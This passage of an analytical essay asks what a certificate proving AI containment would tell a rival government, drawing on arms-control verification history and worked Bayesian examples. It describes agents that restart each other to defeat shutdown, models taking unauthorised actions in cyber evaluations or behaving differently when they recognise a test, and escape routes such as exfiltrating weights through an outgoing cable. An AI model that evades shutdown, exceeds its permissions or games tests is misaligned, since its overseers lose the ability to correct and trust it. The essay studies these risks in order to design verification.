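There is a good argument that they do. Control is an ability, and people who can stop a system, direct it, get the truth from it and undo its mistakes have that ability whether or not they use it. Depending on a system also doesn't mean losing control of it. Countries depend on electricity, but no one says that the power grid is out of control. On this view, gradual disempowerment is a failure of government, which a theorem about software can't reasonably be expected to prevent. Proving all five parts would address most fears about an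 AI that escapes, but not the fear that hostile people will use an obedient one.

The opposing argument is that properties of single systems don't always hold for several systems together. Suppose two agents each restart the other if it goes offline, a common way to keep a service running. Each shuts down when told to, and neither interferes with the other's off switch. But if an operator stops one and then the other, the first will be running again. Engineers could catch this by trying to prove the property for the pair, but nobody has a description of every AI system in a country and how they interact.

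The proofs also depend on the human's judgement, which is a harder problem. Nayebi's agent is guaranteed to be beneficial only if its overseer knows when to switch it off, and the robot in the off-switch game waits for a human only if that person's judgement is good enough. People keep that judgement by using it. If officials come to rely on the machine and their error rate rises from 20% to 45%, the robot in the first example stops waiting for them, even though its program hasn't changed and the theorem about it is still true.

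Proving all five parts would come close to proving control of one system over a few months, if its operators could do the system's work themselves. But a control claim covers every system a state has and extends into the future. The operators' competence is one of the things in doubt across that many systems and that much time.

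## What a rival could conclude from a valid certificate

Suppose a state offers a certificate, the proof is correct, and inspectors confirm that the state's machines match the description in it. How much this should reassure a rival government depends on how likely the state would be to have the same certificate if its AI were not under control.

### One proof, several conclusions

All the numbers in this example are invented. Before seeing any certificate, the rival thinks there is a 50% chance that the other state's control is sound, meaning that its AI systems are under human control and will stay there. Every sound case passes, so a state with sound control can always produce the certificate. Let *q* be the share of unsound cases that pass too. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the rival's confidence should become

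> 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5*q*)

If the certificate proves only that a network's output stays between two bounds, most badly controlled systems would pass as well. This example assumes that a rival is 50% confident that an AI is under control before seeing the certificate, and that every well-controlled system would pass. If 80% of badly controlled systems would also pass, a valid certificate raises the rival's confidence to about 56%. If the certificate proves something that only 10% of them could satisfy, confidence rises to about 91%.

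But suppose that in 30% of the unsound cases, the problem is in a system that the state hasn't declared. Those cases all pass, because the certificate doesn't cover that system. If 10% of the rest pass, *q* is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37.

| What the certificate would expose | Unsound cases that pass | Rival's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Few failures of control | 80% | 56% |
| Most failures, in any system | 10% | 91% |
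| Most failures, in declared systems only | 37% | 73% |
| Every failure, in declared systems only | 30% | 77% |

The theorem is equally certain in all four rows, and only its coverage differs. The 77% in the last row is the highest confidence that any certificate about declared systems could give this rival.

A more suspicious rival ends up less confident after seeing the same evidence. If it starts at 10% confidence, the certificate that raised its neighbour's confidence to 91% raises its own to only 53%.

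Some sound cases may also fail to pass, because a well-controlled system may have no proof short enough to find. If half of the sound cases and 10% of the unsound ones can produce the certificate, a valid certificate raises a rival's confidence that the case is sound from 50% to 83%. A missing certificate lowers it to 36%, which isn't enough to conclude that the case is unsound.

Estimating *q* is hard because there is no record of states that lost control of their AI. Two governments could build 50 test systems with deliberately bad controls and see how many satisfy the specification. If five do, the estimate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 22%. The rival's confidence could then reasonably be between 82% and 97%. This range assumes that real failures resemble the ones the testers thought of.

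### Why counting launchers worked

Arms control has long relied on narrow facts as proxies for a broader threat. *The START Proposal* (Lowenthal, 1982), a study for the US Congress, explains that SALT I, the first Soviet-American agreement on long-range nuclear weapons, limited launchers (silos and submarine tubes) partly because the two sides could monitor them. People feared the warheads, but satellites could not count those inside a missile.

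The launcher count was still informative, because a missile needs a launcher and a silo is hard to hide. But the count alone could not show how many warheads the missiles carried, because a silo counted as one launcher whether its missile had one warhead or ten.

SALT II, signed in 1979, narrowed this gap with a rule that Lowenthal quotes as "Once MIRVed, all MIRVed". A MIRVed missile carries several warheads that can hit different targets. Under the rule, if one side had tested a type of missile with several warheads, the other could assume that every missile of that type carried the largest number seen in tests. Tests were hard to avoid. The US defense secretary, Harold Brown, told the Senate that a new weapon needed 20 to 30 of them before anyone could rely on it, and that the United States could monitor enough of them. Launchers and tests together gave a rough upper bound:

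> warheads ready to fire ≤ sum over all types of (launchers × most warheads tested)

For example, the United States had 550 Minuteman III missiles with three warheads each, or 1,650 in all. It had tested the missile with seven, so a strict count would give 3,850. The rule exaggerated the American force, but a suspicious Soviet planner would rather have a bound that was too high than too low.

The bound had its own assumptions. Two types of Soviet missile left their silos before their engines ignited, so crews could use the silos again, and American intelligence agencies disagreed about how quickly. A state that removed a launcher also had to make it hard to repair, which for a silo meant blowing it up and filling the hole with dirt.

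### Good enough, and in time

Even with these rules, neither side expected to catch every violation. In December 1987, Paul Nitze, an adviser to President Reagan, gave a speech defending the INF Treaty, which banned a whole class of American and Soviet missiles. He argued that verification had to detect any militarily significant violation in time for the United States to respond. The speech appears in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on INF Monitoring* (1988).

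Nitze admitted that the Soviet Union might be able to hide a missile. But he argued that it couldn't test hidden missiles, train troops to use them or maintain bases for them without the United States noticing, and that without those things the missiles would have little military value. The argument connects what inspectors could see to what the United States feared, and it allows for some undetected cheating.

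According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011), American officials called this standard "adequate" verification in the 1970s. Reagan's officials wanted "effective" verification, which would also catch violations that had no military importance but called for a political response. In practice the two standards were similar. Critics on the right thought the older standard was complacent. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* argued that Soviet violations had often been militarily significant, and that it was a mistake to treat secret advantages as too small to matter.

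The Congressional Research Service also describes the Moscow Treaty of 2002, which limited each side to 2,200 deployed strategic warheads but didn't define which warheads counted. Each side declared its own number, and neither could confirm the other's. A promise to keep AI under human control would also be impossible to verify if it didn't define control.

When the secretary of state judges whether the United States could verify an arms control proposal, the U.S. Code requires the secretary to assume that the other side could use every form of concealment the agreement doesn't expressly prohibit. A government could usefully read certificates the same way, assuming that an AI might do anything the theorem doesn't rule out.

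### Chemical plants and biology laboratories

Some threats involve nothing like a missile launcher that inspectors can easily check. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires declarations and inspections, but the Biological Weapons Convention, as the Arms Control Association notes, contains no verification measures. In July 2001 the American negotiator Donald Mahley rejected a draft protocol that would have added some, and the *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) gives his reasons.

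The immediate ingredients of chemical weapons also have commercial uses, but making them economically takes a limited number of plants. The ingredients are toxic and corrosive, so the plants need equipment that inspectors can recognise. States can declare all such plants and let inspectors visit each one regularly. If inspectors find an undeclared plant of this kind, the omission alone is suspicious.

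Biology offers nothing similar. One problem, raised at a U.S. House hearing, is that the same microbe and equipment can make a vaccine one day and a weapon the next. Mahley said the United States alone had thousands of relevant facilities, perhaps tens of thousands, and that they kept changing, so inspectors would have visited an almost random sample of an almost random list. His government had also considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that even those wouldn't produce useful, accurate or complete information.

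Another official, Edward Lacey, told Congress that the protocol could certify neither compliance nor violation, according to the International Information Programs' *U.S. Official Testifies on Biological Weapons Convention Protocol* (2001). Others disagreed strongly, and an Arms Control Association article had said before the decision that rejecting the protocol would be "a stunning mistake". States are still negotiating, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that compliance and verification were among the seven subjects of a working group that met in August 2026, with five negotiating days left to finish its report.

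AI partly resembles both cases. Advanced chips, like chemical ingredients, come from a few recognisable factories. A model's behaviour on those chips is closer to biology, since the same model can repair a security flaw for one user and exploit it for another.

### Looking for an AI launcher

A property of an AI system would be as useful as a launcher count in arms control only if it ruled out something the system needs to escape control. Local robustness doesn't qualify, because a system can escape without misreading a slightly altered image. Training computation is a better candidate, but its link to danger weakens every year as algorithms improve.

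To copy itself elsewhere, a model has to get its weights out of the building, so a limit on outgoing data may be the best property to certify against this kind of escape. Scher and Thiergart discuss limiting how much data can pass in and out of a group of chips, so that the group can answer users in text but can't efficiently join a training run spread over many sites. The same limit would slow an escape.

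Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, stored in one byte each, and the only cable out of the data centre carries at most 10,000 bytes per second. At about four bytes per token, it can carry 2,500 tokens per second, enough to serve quite a few users. Sending all the weights would take 100 million seconds, or a little over three years. Engineers could prove that a small program never sends data faster than this, using an invariant like the one for the spending limit, and inspectors could check that there is only one cable. The operators would then have time to respond, as Nitze asked.

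A rival would learn a lot from this certificate, but only about one route. The model might still compress its weights or send instructions for building a smaller successor, and someone could carry a disk out the door. The model could also do harm with ordinary text, without ever copying itself. Passive loss of control may not involve any single step that a certificate could block.

A much smaller violation is also likely to be significant with AI than with nuclear arms. Lowenthal reports that some analysts thought the superpowers' arsenals were so large that undetected cheating couldn't upset the balance, though he warned that this would change as arsenals shrank. SALT II would have allowed each side 2,250 launchers, so a few hidden missiles would have made little difference. One escaped AI, if capable, might be enough to make a significant difference, and it wouldn't need test flights, trained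 crews or a base. It might also act within hours.

A state has its own reasons to keep control of its AI, so a rival might start out well above 50% confident that it has done so. Donald Rumsfeld, as US defense secretary, similarly defended the Moscow Treaty's lack of verification by saying that neither side had an interest in evading its terms. But arms inspectors mainly wanted to know whether the other side was lying. A government can sincerely believe that its AI is under control and be wrong, and good motives do nothing to rule out that mistake.

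### Dong Ting on standards and proof

Dong Ting (2026), in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, gives a Chinese scholar's view of what would count as reassurance. Dong, an associate professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, published the article on 13 August 2026. It begins with a report from Britain's AI Security Institute that agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models took 19 unauthorised actions during controlled cyber evaluations. Dong accepts that frontier models pose real dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry.

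Dong's complaint is about who sets the standards. The example is Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company first released only to selected institutions. Dong writes that such a model is judged dangerous mostly by standards that American institutions wrote for American products. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the developer assessed the model alone or with those institutions. Some organisations then get full access and others get none, and Dong thinks this depends more on geopolitical camp than on safety record. Dong argues that terms such as "safety case" and "frontier threshold" have "quietly doubled as tools of industrial policy", protecting certain firms and making export controls look respectable.

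Dong sees reasons for distrust on both sides. Beijing can't separate an evaluation system built around closed American models from the interests of the companies that own them, and Washington gets little reassurance from an open safety pledge that no outsider can check. Dong doesn't think the two sides should wait for trust, since the Cold War powers didn't, and would rather build technical means that let them rely on it less.

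Those means are mostly tests and records. Before release, third parties would run repeatable tests of whether a model can write attack code, spread dangerous knowledge, deceive and manipulate. After release, tamper-evident logs would record which model ran, which tools it used and what it did. Cryptography could prove facts about these events without exposing weights or data, but hiding the weights doesn't let a proof establish anything broader.

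Despite its title, the article has only one sentence on mathematical proof. Dong says proof can sometimes settle whether code written by a model behaves as claimed. Dong doesn't suggest that anyone could prove the model itself safe.

Dong also warns that past arms inspections offer only limited guidance, because AI models are opaque, change quickly and may behave differently when they recognise a test. Dong concludes that verification "cannot be a one-off certificate" and has to be continuous, independent and jointly designed. Even then, the choice of red lines and the origin of test data would remain political issues.

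Researchers in the United States and Britain have reached some of the same conclusions. Baker and colleagues don't treat compliance with a rule as evidence that the rule works, and Harack and colleagues write that all verification tools are imperfect and that states often have to combine them. They differ from Dong mainly in emphasis. Dong worries about who writes the standard and says little about systems that a state never declares, while the RAND and Oxford authors devote much of their effort to hidden computing.

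*Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026), from the Vienna disarmament centre VCDNP, says that verification must be feasible, effective and acceptable to all parties. An American certificate against an American specification could be feasible and effective but unacceptable to China, and the United States could likewise reject a Chinese one.

### Choosing what to prove

A state that offers a certificate has normally chosen what to prove. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two governments are discussing ten properties. A sound system has all ten, while an unsound system has each one with 50% probability, independently of the others. The rival initially believes there is a 50% chance that the system is sound.

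| Who chooses | Unsound cases that pass | Rival's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The prover picks any one it can prove | 99.9% | 50% |
| The rival picks one at random | 50% | 67% |
| The rival requires all ten | 0.1% | 99.9% |

In the top row, an unsound system almost always has at least one property that can be proved, so the rival learns practically nothing from the certificate. The same theorem would have been informative if the rival had asked for it. The last row is too optimistic, because real properties tend to fail together. The governments could still avoid the worst of the cherry-picking by agreeing on the list of properties before anyone attempts a proof. They could also agree in advance on which system to certify, since a state with 40 agents might otherwise choose the best-behaved one.

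Someone also has to write each property down exactly. A rule about file paths may overlook "..", which refers to the parent directory, and whoever wrote the rule may know this when the reader doesn't. Nitze similarly warned that counting rules, which people tend to dismiss as technical details, could make an unequal arms control agreement look equal if they undercounted the systems that mainly one side had. In AI, a rule that counts only connections to outside addresses would favour a state whose agents do their riskiest work on internal networks.

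A partial remedy, borrowed from arms control, is to judge a system by the most it could do. Under the warhead rule, it didn't matter how many warheads the United States said it had put on a Minuteman. Similarly, a specification could treat an agent with a web browser as able to reach any website, whatever its operators say they use it for. The author's description of normal use would then be irrelevant. But states whose agents use their tools sparingly would be penalised, and would probably object.

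### After the next update

Retraining also voids any certificate about a network's weights. A proof about the containment layer still holds, but the rival may no longer be able to conclude from it that the AI is under control. For example, the containment layer might allow an agent to send text to customers. A weak model might do nothing dangerous with that permission, while its successor might persuade a customer to run a program. The proof holds for both models, but the successor can do more harm without violating the proven property.

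Suppose a certificate leaves a rival 91% confident that an AI is under control, and each monthly update has a 2% chance of ending that control. With no new evidence, the rival's confidence after a year should be 0.91 × 0.98¹², or about 71%.

On-site inspections under the INF Treaty ended in May 2001, ten years after the two sides had eliminated the missiles, and this left the treaty vulnerable to violation, according to the Foreign Service Journal (2020). The United States later accused Russia of breaking the treaty and withdrew in 2019. By contrast, the Congressional Research Service counted more than 1,700 exchanges of notifications and 33 inspections in the first 11 months of New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range weapons. AI models change faster than missiles, so a claim that an AI is under control would probably need at least as much checking.

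### A proof inside a safety case

A safety case puts a proof next to the other evidence it needs. Scher and Thiergart list four kinds of argument that a developer might make in one:

- Inability: the system isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe.
- Control: measures around the system would stop it from causing one.
- Trustworthiness: it could cause one but will behave well.
- Deference: AI advisers that people have reason to trust say that it is safe.

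Containment proofs fit best under control. For the agent in the state weather service, the case might look like this:

| Claim in the case | Evidence | What a proof adds |
|---|---|---|
| The framework sends only listed requests | A certificate that the rival checks itself | Nearly everything |
| The certified framework is the one running | Inspection, tamper-evident logs | Little |
| The agent has no other way out | A search of cables, accounts and shared services | Little |
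| The listed requests can't add up to an escape | Attacks by the rival's own experts, tests of the model's abilities | Some, for sequences that someone can describe exactly |
| The operators would notice trouble and act | Surprise drills, records of overruled advice | Nothing |
| The case still holds after changes | Agreed triggers for a new review | A quick recheck, if only the model has changed |

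Scher and Thiergart suggest that once an international body had approved the case, verifiers could rerun parts of the training to confirm that it matched the plan, and keep the weights in a few secure places where they could check that the promised controls were running. They expect that a developer might have reasons to depart from its own case, because following one can be expensive and a case that covers only AI research would rule out using the same system to run a drug company, however profitable that might be. They note that someone still has to make sure the case is good, since a developer could fully comply with a bad one.

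Dong's objection applies here too, because Dong says "safety case" is one of the terms that have become tools of industrial policy. A safety case that only one side designed would probably persuade only that side, so the two governments would need to agree on what it must contain and who runs the tests.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 40% of unsound cases would pass the proof, 30% would survive the rival's attacks and 50% would pass the drills. If the three checks are independent, 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 6% of unsound cases pass all of them. A rival that was initially 50% confident that the case was sound would be 94% confident after it passed all three checks, compared with 71% after the proof alone. The checks may well not be independent, though, because a model that recognises an attack as a test may also recognise a drill as one.

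If 30% of the unsound cases lie in undeclared systems, the same three checks bring the rival's confidence only to 75%. Nothing more the state could prove about its weather agent would raise it above 77%. Inspections that exposed two-thirds of the undeclared cases would raise it to 88%.
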